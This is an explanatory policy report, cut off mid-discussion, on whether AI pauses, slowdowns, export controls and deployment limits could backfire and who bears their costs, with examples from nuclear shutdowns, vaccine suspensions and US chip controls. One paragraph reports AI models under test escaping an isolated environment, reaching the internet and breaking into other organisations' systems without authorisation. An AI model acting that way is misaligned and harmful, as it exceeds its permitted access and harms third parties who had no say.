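# Deciding on AI Policies That Might Backfire and That Cost Other People

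## What does it mean for an AI measure to have uncertain effects and costs for third parties?

Governments that want to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) can restrict how fast companies develop new systems, who may buy the chips and services that development needs, and who may use the finished systems. These restrictions all have costs, and officials often cannot tell beforehand whether a given measure will do more good than harm. Much of the cost can also fall on people who had no say in the measure and gain nothing from it. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts studied both problems long before AI, mostly in relation to pollution, water supply and climate change, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

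### The measures

A pause is a temporary stop to developing or training AI systems above some level of capability, meant to give researchers and regulators time to make such systems safe. A slowdown has the same purpose but reduces the pace of progress instead of stopping it. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came out in favour of a slowdown in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes "pacing", in which companies keep training models but take enough time to safeguard each one, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He thinks that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

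An export control forbids selling listed goods or services to certain countries or buyers, or requires a licence to do so. It is meant to keep powerful chips from governments and firms that the exporting country does not trust. A deployment limit restricts who may use an AI system or for what, and can include a ban or a forced withdrawal. It is meant to keep a finished system away from people who might misuse it, or from tasks where its mistakes would be dangerous.

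One American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines all of these. Superintelligence here roughly means AI that surpasses human intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on 3 September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, and it would direct the United States to use policies such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Companies would also need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

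### Net effect and baseline

The net effect of a measure is its total benefits minus its total harms, compared with what would have happened without it. The sign of the net effect is positive if the measure helps overall and negative if it harms overall.

The baseline is what would have happened without the measure. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) likewise define it as the state of the economy without the regulation, and the analyst measures the regulation's effects as differences from that state. Nobody observes the baseline once a measure is in force. Whittington stresses in *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis* that it is an uncertain forecast, and that even assuming things will stay as they are is a forecast.

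Because AI is changing quickly, it is very important to compare a policy's results with what would have happened without it, rather than with conditions before it. If a country limits the use of some AI system and cyberattacks keep rising, the limit may still have helped, if attacks would have risen faster without it. People who talk about "the cost of doing nothing" often confuse the same two comparisons. Whittington notes that the phrase can mean either the benefit a policy would bring or the gap between today and a worse future, and that these amounts differ unless the policy would close the whole gap.

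Interested parties can also choose a baseline that produces the verdict they want, picking a forecast with large benefits or small costs to make a measure look good, or the reverse to make it look bad. Whittington therefore recommends that analysts routinely use several baselines, which makes the assumptions visible. He adds that groups that interpret the science differently, or have different ideological expectations, may each want their own baseline included before they accept the analysis as legitimate.

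### How a sign can flip

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. A government is considering a one-year pause on training its country's most advanced AI systems. Count everything in one unit, whatever it may be. The delay holds back useful products, which costs 40 units. Without the pause, accidents with the new systems would do 100 units of damage. If foreign firms wait as well, the pause prevents all of this damage. If they carry on, it prevents none, because the same dangerous systems then appear abroad. (The worry is a real one: part of Amodei's plan, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), is to coordinate with authoritarian governments so that firms in China and elsewhere do not speed up while American firms hold back.)

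Decision theorists would set this out as a grid, which Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, calls a state-consequence matrix. Each row is an act, each column is a way the world might turn out, and each cell holds the consequence. For the act "pause" the two cells are 100 − 40 = +60 if foreign firms wait and 0 − 40 = −40 if they do not. Standard theory then gives each column a probability and ranks the acts by their average value. If *p* is the chance that foreign firms wait, the expected net effect of the pause is

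100*p* − 40,

which is zero when *p* is exactly 40 percent. Small changes around that point reverse the verdict:

| Chance that foreign firms wait | Damage without the pause | Damage the pause prevents, on average | Cost of delay | Expected net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 100 | 42 | 40 | +2 |
| 38% | 100 | 38 | 40 | −2 |
| 42% | 90 | 37.8 | 40 | −2.2 |
| 38% | 110 | 41.8 | 40 | +1.8 |

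The top two rows differ only in the probability, by four percentage points, but the pause is worth doing in the first and not in the second. A forecaster probably could not reliably tell 42 percent from 38 percent for an event of this kind.

In the third row the probability is back at 42 percent, but the baseline has changed. Perhaps the companies would have let outside evaluators in anyway (Anthropic has committed to this), and the evaluators would have caught enough faults to reduce the damage from 100 to 90. The same pause then has less damage to prevent. In the fourth row the systems would have been more dangerous than expected, and a pause that looked bad at 38 percent looks good.

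The expected net effect of +2 is an average of two possible outcomes. An actual pause would end at +60 or −40, and people might still disagree afterwards about which had occurred. The example is also deliberately close to its break-even point. Someone who thinks accidents would do 1,000 units of damage needs only a 4 percent chance that foreign firms will wait, so the difference between 38 and 42 percent wouldn't change that person's decision.

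### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Most later writers start from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Insurers have records of thousands of house fires, but no government has comparable records of AI pauses from which to calculate a probability such as 42 percent.

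Knight also saw that people put numbers on such situations anyway. They express an opinion as "so many successes in so many trials" and then feel towards it as they would towards any other probability. The 42 percent in the example is such a number. He even held that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to someone dealing with one isolated case on its merits. Decision theorists have since proposed rules that don't require a single probability, such as judging each act by its worst outcome, and they disagree about when to use them.

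Deep uncertainty goes further than missing odds. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy for the research institute RAND, define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the models that describe how the main forces work on each other (does a chip embargo slow a rival down, or does it push the rival to build its own chips?);
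- the probabilities of the key variables in those models (how likely is it that foreign firms wait?);
- how to value the outcomes (how much earlier would a cure have to come to make up for a slightly higher chance of a catastrophe?).

The AI questions in brackets are this report's own illustrations, but each is the subject of a live dispute. The words "cannot agree" mean that deep uncertainty can exist even when everyone is confident, if they are confident of different things. More data helps with some of these disagreements but does little to settle those about values.

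In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) rank situations by how uncertain they are. Someone choosing a supermarket queue can roughly estimate the odds. Keeping an umbrella in the car makes sense when there are a few plausible futures but their odds are unknown. Under deep uncertainty, there are very many plausible futures, or people know only that they do not know. Policy analysis usually starts from a prediction, and Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that doing so under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

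### Doubt about size and doubt about sign

Being unsure how much a measure will help is different from being unsure whether it will help at all. When the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France was planned, it was clear that people would use it, but not how many. Marchau and colleagues recount that most forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries, and that twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still had not reached the predicted number of passengers. The error had devastating consequences for the project.

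Climate researchers face uncertainty about both the size and the direction of change. Their estimates of how much average temperature will rise differ greatly between scenarios, but they agree that it will rise. Marchau and colleagues point out that for particular regions, such as California, even the direction of change can be hard to determine. A water manager who knows that the region will get drier, but not by how much, can build some extra storage now and add to it later, but one who doesn't know whether it will get drier or wetter can't tell which choice is the cautious one.

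Doubt about whether a measure helps or harms is harder to handle than doubt about how much it helps. If a measure is sure to do some good, a government has to judge whether the good outweighs the costs, and it can start small or do a little more than seems necessary as a precaution. If the measure may do harm, doing more of it may do more harm, so neither doing more nor doing less is clearly safer. The case for imposing its costs on other people is also weaker, since they may bear those costs for something that makes matters worse.

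Uncertainty about the size of a policy's benefit can also make it unclear whether the policy does more good than harm. Suppose everyone agrees that a pause prevents between 10 and 90 units of damage and costs 40. Its net effect could be anything from a loss of 30 to a gain of 50, even though nobody believes that the pause backfires in the sense of making accidents more frequent. If the pause can also cause accidents, for instance by moving the work to less careful firms, the loss could be greater than 30.

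### Who may pay

A third party bears a cost of a measure but did not decide on it and is not the person or firm whose conduct it targets. Under a control on chip exports, the chip maker is a target because the rule forbids it to sell, and so is a foreign laboratory whose military work the rule is meant to stop. A hospital in the laboratory's country that wanted the same chips to read scans is a third party, and so is a small firm that made parts for the chip maker. Third parties can live in the country that adopts the measure as well as abroad, because voting for a government does not amount to deciding on each of its measures.

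The groups that may pay for restrictions on AI include:

- foreign users and firms, who may lose a product or a supply because of the country they are in;
- suppliers of the restricted companies, from component makers to the builders of data centres, who may lose orders;
- patients waiting for treatments that AI might help to find sooner (Amodei, who wants a slowdown, also believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later);
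- workers whose jobs depend on building the restricted systems or on using them, although a slower pace may protect the jobs of others;
- researchers in poorer countries, who may depend on foreign chips, models and computing services and have few substitutes;
- future people, who would inherit any delay in medicine and economic growth, and whom no government can consult.

Whether a measure leaves a group worse off depends on that group's baseline, meaning how it would have fared without the measure. In Whittington's example, an analyst who wants to know how flood protection affects rich and poor households has to forecast each income group's flood risk without the protection. Similarly, if a rule forbids the sale of the newest chips, a university that could never have afforded them loses nothing directly, while a better-funded one may lose a research programme.

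Leaving AI unregulated imposes costs on outsiders too. In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. It later acknowledged that they had also got into four other services. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations without authorisation during outside evaluations, and Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company. None of these victims had decided how the models would be tested. Amodei says the OpenAI incident did minimal economic damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Philosophers disagree about whether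 imposing a cost is worse than allowing one, but a calculation of net effect has to include both the patients who may wait longer if a government restricts AI and the companies that may be hacked if it doesn't.

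## How can a measure meant to reduce harm increase it?

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton tried to explain why deliberate action so often has results that nobody planned. People don't know enough, and they rarely have time to find out more before they must act. They make mistakes, often by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may also care so much about the immediate result that they ignore later ones, a tendency Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", or feel that their values require an action whatever its consequences. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example was the socialist forecast that wealth would gather in ever fewer hands, which encouraged workers to organise and so slowed the process.

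Merton added that unplanned results need not be bad, but people who worry about AI restrictions usually have the bad ones in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists fourteen ways in which an AI pause, or merely a campaign for one, could do harm. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. In his own models, though, the best course is often to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it. Several items on his list resemble failures that economists and public-health researchers have measured in other fields.

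### The activity moves elsewhere

If a rule stops some people from doing something but the demand for it remains, other people may do it instead, which makes matters worse if they are less careful. The one-year pause in the invented example lost 40 units if foreign firms carried on. It would lose 70 if those firms' systems did 130 units of damage instead of 100.

Bostrom worries that a pause could drive AI work underground, or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. Under an international agreement, some parties might cheat by running covert programmes. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, similarly argues that firms can respond to AI regulation in general by splitting a system into parts or relabelling it to stay below a legal threshold, which moves the risk to places that regulators watch less closely. Paz argues from complex systems theory and offers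 no measurements.

Economists measured displacement after Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011, following the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. For a baseline, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly power-plant data to predict what each German plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

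The benefits of the phase-out, a lower risk of accidents and less waste to store, are much harder to measure, as Deschenes (2022) acknowledges in *Out of phase*. Jarvis and colleagues still conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. The working-paper version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019), released three years before publication, put the cost at about 12 billion dollars a year. The published estimate was much lower, but both versions found a net cost.

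In Japan the harm came partly through higher electricity prices. All of the country's reactors had stopped within 14 months of the accident, and power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, which cost more. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used the fact that some regions had depended on nuclear power much more than others. From January 2011 to December 2014, household electricity prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but by only 14 percent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. The government had to approve each increase based on the companies' costs, so the price changes probably were not caused by changes in household demand.

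Neidell and colleagues studied monthly data from 21 large Japanese cities for 2007 to 2014. When electricity prices rose by 10 percent, households used about 3 percent less electricity two months later, and the response was stronger in winter than in summer. Cold weather raised the death rate more where electricity cost more. The researchers calculate that higher prices caused about 320 additional deaths a year in these cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, so if the rest of the country reacted the same way, the national total exceeds 4,500.

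They compare this with the accident itself, citing a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. These add up to slightly more than the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities, so their claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on the national extrapolation. A government needs a slightly different comparison, because the accident had already happened and stopping the other reactors could only prevent another one. The net effect of the shutdown is the deaths from cold and from extra air pollution (which the 1,280 do not include) minus the deaths that running the reactors might have caused. Neidell and colleagues do not estimate that last number. The evacuation was also a protective measure, and by these figures it killed far more people than the radiation will.

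Displacement matters less when nobody else can easily take over. In AI, this depends largely on how far ahead the restricted developers are. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer that pauses alone while a follower six months behind carries on. In the model, the leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, although that figure largely reflects an assumption about how fast the follower catches up. Bostrom thinks real leads are now only a few months and that it is unclear who is ahead. Restricting an input that few firms make, such as advanced chips, avoids the problem for a while, but it may also lead the excluded country to build its own industry, as many people argue has happened in China.

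### Progress builds up during the halt

An overhang is unused potential that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump afterwards. The research group AI Impacts illustrates the worry in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* with an imagined five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so once it ended, developers could train systems with far more computing power than before, and capabilities would grow extremely fast. Bostrom adds that algorithms would also improve, and that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In his extreme case, a pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run dangerous AI, and by then nobody can control it.

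Much depends on what continues during the pause. Suppose that developers normally quadruple the computing power of their largest training runs every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Together, these make effective computing power 14 times larger after one year and 196 times larger after two. The table shows three things that could happen during a two-year pause. All the figures except the 3.5 are invented.

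| During a two-year pause | Growth in effective computing power that developers could use | Normal progress stored up | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks and algorithms advance at full speed | 196 times | 24 months | None |
| Chip stocks grow 1.5 times and algorithms improve 2 times a year | 9 times | 10 months | 14 months |
| Neither advances | None | None | 24 months |

The stored progress makes the pause worse than no pause only if danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of development. Suppose developers use up the stored progress in four months. In the top row, they then make 24 months' worth of progress at six times the normal speed. If the danger in each month is proportional to the speed, it is six times as high for one-sixth of the time, so the total is the same as without the pause. If the danger rises with the square of the speed, perhaps because people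 have too little time to notice problems, it is 36 times as high for one-sixth of the time, so the total is six times as large. Safety research during the pause would then have to remove 83 percent of the danger to bring the total back to what it would have been without the pause.

In the middle row, developers cover 10 months' worth of progress at 2.5 times the normal speed and the other 14 months' worth at the normal speed. With the same squared relationship, the total danger is 10 × 2.5 + 14 = 39, compared with 24 without the pause. Safety research would have to remove 38 percent of the danger to bring it back down to 24.

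*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a fuller model, which also counts the danger from the existence of a system of a given capability. That exposure continues while a laboratory pauses. Computing power also keeps growing, so after the pause the laboratory passes through each later stage faster and spends less time exposed to it. The pause doesn't change the total danger from the development steps themselves, as in the proportional case above. Even a pause that teaches researchers nothing therefore lowers the total risk if it begins early in the modelled period. It raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8, because it prolongs exposure to a more capable system and fewer stages remain in which to make up for that. The result for early pauses assumes that danger is proportional to speed. According to the paper, faster catch-up could add risk if danger rises more steeply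 than that.

It is hard to say which row of the table is most realistic. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, asks whether a laboratory that pauses the growth of its training runs would later resume its old rate of growth or catch up to where it would have been. Companies may not spend billions on chips they can't use, although they might if they expect the pause to end soon. Algorithmic progress is harder to hold back. Researchers need computing power for experiments, so limiting it should slow them down somewhat. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counted how many known innovations would have been possible under various caps and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Only caps set at a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power used to train the leading models of 2025 looked as if they might.

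AI Impacts also looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no clear examples. The LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* mentions two partial exceptions, land speed records and perhaps the United States Navy between the world wars. The lack of clear examples is only weak evidence about AI, because few technologies have had inputs that improved as quickly as AI's while a rule held back the technology itself.

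A better reply is that the overhang argument usually proves less than its supporters need. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that a pause does harm on balance from the claim that it helps less than people think. Stored progress alone supports only the second claim. Even if the delay disappears completely, as in the top row of the table, developers end up roughly where they would have been anyway, and safety researchers have had two more years. To show that the pause does harm, one must also show that danger rises faster than speed and that the government will lift the limit all at once rather than in steps, which would spread out the jump.

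Raising the limit in steps does not help if someone breaks the agreement first. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that a follower cheating from the first day of a mutual pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it started after 24 months of full compliance, it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have more computing power. The longer such a pause holds, the less time the other parties have to notice a cheater and respond.

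### People take more risks when they feel protected

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers respond to safer cars by driving less carefully. Engineering studies had implied that deaths on American roads would have been 20 percent higher without the legally required safety devices. Peltzman found that changes in behaviour cancelled out almost all of this benefit. In his data on trends over time, fewer people in cars died but more pedestrians did, so some of the harm fell on people the devices did not protect. His comparison between states did not show this pattern.

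Later research has been more favorable to the devices. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove more dangerously. People seem most likely to respond to protection by taking more risk when they notice it, gain from the added risk, and don't bear all of the resulting harm themselves.

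An AI safety certificate could meet these conditions. A hospital might check a certified system's advice less carefully than an uncertified one's, and patients would suffer most of the harm from any mistakes. This is a conjecture, and nobody has yet measured the effect for AI certificates. Bostrom worries about a related problem, "safety theater", in which badly designed rules slow down useful applications and divert staff from safety work to paperwork without reducing the real risks. Making firms liable for the harm they cause, even when they hold a certificate, would weaken both effects.

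### Nobody believes the next warning

Bostrom suggests that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Calls for a pause could also have this effect if governments ignore them and no catastrophe follows. Anyone who warns about unlikely events faces this problem, since someone who rightly thinks that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe justifies a pause will look wrong nine times out of ten.

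In March 2021, many European governments suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine as a precaution after reports of rare blood clots. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* lists 17 European Union countries that had done so by 16 March. Two days later, the European Medicines Agency announced that the vaccine was safe and its benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries resumed vaccinations after about a week. Critics had warned that the suspension would damage confidence in vaccines during the pandemic.

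*The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared the change in vaccination rates in 19 countries that paused the vaccine with the change in 9 that did not. Uptake of a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower in the countries that paused, and uptake of both doses was 1.49 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the reported figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way for first doses and more than three for both doses, so the study could have missed a moderate loss. People in the nine other countries had also read the news about the vaccine, which would make the two groups look more alike.

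Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, avoided that last problem by comparing answers week by week in a survey of more than 35,000 people in the EU. The share who said they were unlikely to get vaccinated rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspension, and then the effect mostly faded. People with little trust in science reacted much more strongly than those with a lot of trust, who hardly reacted. Other events that week would also affect this comparison, but the two studies are fairly consistent. The suspension seems to have frightened people briefly, without a large lasting effect on how many got vaccinated.

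Jain and Lorgelly think it helped that the pause was short and the public statements were reassuring. The pause also wasn't really a false alarm, since 12 of the 28 countries restricted the vaccine for younger people from April. An AI pause that lasted for years and ended without any finding would test public patience more. Bostrom also fears that agitation for a pause could polarise opinion and make some people violent, or lead AI companies to unite defensively and push safety researchers aside.

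### Exemptions, large firms and enforcers

Governments rarely apply restrictions to their own armed forces. The EU's AI Act, for instance, exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes. If a pause has such an exemption, researchers and money can move from civilian laboratories to military ones, which have more interest in destructive uses and face less public scrutiny. Bostrom adds that military projects may be less competent at making AI do what people intend, and could make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power. This shift requires a military that can afford advanced AI and staff who are willing to move. Governments could close the exemption, but most would resist letting inspectors see secret work, which closing it would require.

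Rules can also favour large companies, because complying often costs a small company about as much as a large one. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that soon after the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers. The market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated, since websites tended to keep the biggest ones. An AI licence that costs every applicant the same amount could have a similar effect. Exempting small developers would help, but only if they can't build dangerous systems.

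Enforcing a pause also gives governments more power. They have to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and what the owners do with them, so proposals include a central register of chips and devices that report each chip's location. A later government could use this system for other purposes, and Bostrom fears that a strong enforcement system could move the world in a totalitarian direction. In the Effective Altruism Forum debate about *AI pause will likely backfire*, one participant replies that people made the same objection to controls on nuclear weapons, and that countries have mostly contained those weapons without a global dictatorship. The comparison is encouraging, but AI chips have many more civilian users than uranium enrichment does, so monitoring chips may intrude on far more people.

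### Temporary rules that stay

Bostrom's last item is a pause that governments present as brief but that never ends. He suggests two ways this could happen. People often care much more about today than about tomorrow, so officials may postpone the launch of an advanced AI system each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even without weakness of will, if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, waiting a few more decades may be in their interest, and later in their successors' interest too. He expects competition between countries to prevent an endless delay, unless one country or one international body controls the decision.

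Japan's nuclear halt lasted much longer than the vaccine suspensions. When the reactors stopped, nobody had fixed a date for restarting them. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015, more than four years after the accident. The vaccine suspensions mostly ended within days because the European Medicines Agency had one question to answer and did so quickly, although Denmark and Norway never resumed. A pause on AI is more likely to end on time if the law specifies which question the pause is meant to settle and who will settle it. An expiry date also helps, because people who want to extend the pause must then argue for it again.

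### How the risks depend on who pauses

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause, which run different risks.

| Who pauses | What ends the pause | Main risks, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer, using up its own lead | A competitor catches up | Fewer than for the others, but the lead may be too short to be useful |
| One government, by law | The government lifts the ban | Bureaucracy, a shift to military work, and a ban that lasts too long |
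| Many governments, by agreement | The parties lift it, or the agreement collapses | With strict enforcement, a permanent ban or an oppressive global regime; with weak enforcement, development by the least cooperative states |

He thinks a limited agreement might avoid some of these problems. For example, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

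Some of the dangers on his list don't depend much on who pauses. A campaign for a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and make countries compete harder. A pause could also cause a recession, which might leave people more pessimistic and more inclined to fight over limited resources. And it would prolong dangers that more advanced AI might help reduce, including those from existing AI systems.

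Unplanned effects can also be good. Bostrom notes that even a failed campaign for a pause could increase funding for AI safety, as a more acceptable alternative to a pause, or make governments prepare more seriously. Germany invested in renewable energy faster after its reactors closed, although Jarvis and colleagues found that this did not prevent the increase in coal use.

### A halt that most people judge a success

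In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried most about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and about inserting genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched safety precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the moratorium, and it ended when its organisers had said it would.

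The moratorium is weaker evidence that a pause can work than it seems. The feared outbreaks never happened, even after regulators had relaxed the rules and far more laboratories were using the technique. The experiments were probably much less dangerous than the scientists had feared, so the moratorium probably prevented little harm. Nobody can know what would have happened if the experiments had gone ahead, and much of the praise for the moratorium comes from people who took part. The evidence better supports the claim that the halt did little damage and helped scientists keep the public's trust.

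The guidelines that followed did displace some research. In 1978 a Harvard group trying to clone the human insulin gene had to work at Porton Down, a British centre for biological weapons defence research, because it needed a laboratory with very strict containment. Its rival, the new company Genentech, used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover, and produced human insulin first.

The moratorium also had advantages that an AI pause would lack. It covered a few kinds of experiment for less than a year, in a small field whose members mostly knew each other and had no products to sell. Anyone who broke it would have struggled to publish the results. AI companies have enormous investments at stake, and they can profit from a system without publishing how they made it.

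### From reactors and vaccines to AI

Researchers could measure the effects of the nuclear and vaccine halts because some places halted while others didn't, or because detailed records let them predict what would have happened without a halt. A worldwide AI pause would leave no country to compare with. If only some countries paused, the others would be affected too, just as the AstraZeneca halts probably affected countries that kept using the vaccine.

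Researchers are also more likely to find the harms of a precaution than its benefits, because statistics record deaths in cold weather and from air pollution but not the accidents that a shutdown prevents. People are more likely to cite a precaution when it went wrong, so the share of known cases that backfired doesn't reliably indicate how likely a pause on AI is to backfire. The cases are more useful for working out what to ask about a particular proposal, such as who will take over the restricted work and what will end the restriction.

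Jarvis and colleagues could estimate the effects of the German closures because they had hourly records for each power plant. A government considering an AI pause could start collecting similar records before the pause begins, including who trains large systems, how much computing power they use, and how often something goes wrong.

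## What have export controls on AI chips achieved, and who paid for them?

No government has yet imposed a general pause on AI development, but the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. Researchers have four years of evidence about this large AI restriction, including some on whether a country cut off from an important product will learn to make its own.

### Four years of changing rules

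The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued its first broad rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule restricted sales to China of advanced chips, supercomputers and the machines that make advanced chips. A second rule, in October 2023, also covered some less powerful chips. BIS had seen Chinese buyers obtain restricted goods through third countries, so it extended some requirements to Vietnam, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

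The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with easier terms for 18 countries and import caps for most others. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but just before that date BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

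The controls on China itself then tightened briefly and loosened again. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's leading AI chips, had developed the weaker H20 to stay within the limits. The US government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of it. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case if an independent laboratory tested every shipment. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists a further condition, that the computing power exported must not exceed half of what goes to US customers. According to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*, deliveries stalled even with licences because of customs disputes and American monitoring requirements, and Chinese officials were advising companies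 to buy domestic chips.

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits this. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Chips installed years ago can also need a licence if their data centre starts to serve such customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

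The new rule may not survive a lawsuit. BIS used to advise that export law did not cover providing computing power, and it had supported a bill to change that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. The Commerce Department had already stretched its export powers in June 2026, when it used them to make Anthropic withdraw two AI models.

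### From chips to capability

BIS says the controls are meant to restrict China's ability to buy and to manufacture chips that are critical for military advantage. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Chinese companies obtain fewer advanced foreign chips.
2. Chinese factories can't replace them, because they lack the best chipmaking machines.
3. With less computing power, Chinese developers train weaker AI systems or can serve fewer users.
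4. China's armed forces and security services gain less from AI.

Smuggling and renting weaken the first step, and a stronger domestic industry weakens the second. More efficient algorithms weaken the third. The fourth fails if useful military systems need only modest computing power, and there is little public evidence on whether they do.

Weak steps make the controls less useful, but the controls backfire only if Chinese AI ends up stronger than it would have been without them. That could happen if Chinese companies develop something they would otherwise have kept buying.

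### Two studies with opposite results

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on an older American rule. In 2006 BIS proposed to restrict 77 categories of goods with both civilian and military uses, if the exporter had reason to think they were meant for military use in China. It dropped 18 categories after public comments, and the final rule of June 2007 covered the other 59. The paper compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with a baseline group that had imported only from the 18, and followed both groups until 2013.

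The rule reduced trade far more than its wording suggests. American exporters found it hard to tell which Chinese buyers had military ties, and many avoided doubtful sales. The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, relative to the comparison group. The firms replaced some of these goods with imports from other countries, but their total imports of them still fell by 55.4 percent.

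The same firms raised their spending on research and development by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Applications grew both in the technologies the rule covered and in others. Chinese companies that supplied the affected firms with similar goods applied for 361 percent more patents in the restricted technologies, an increase of about 0.07 applications per supplier from an average of roughly 0.02.

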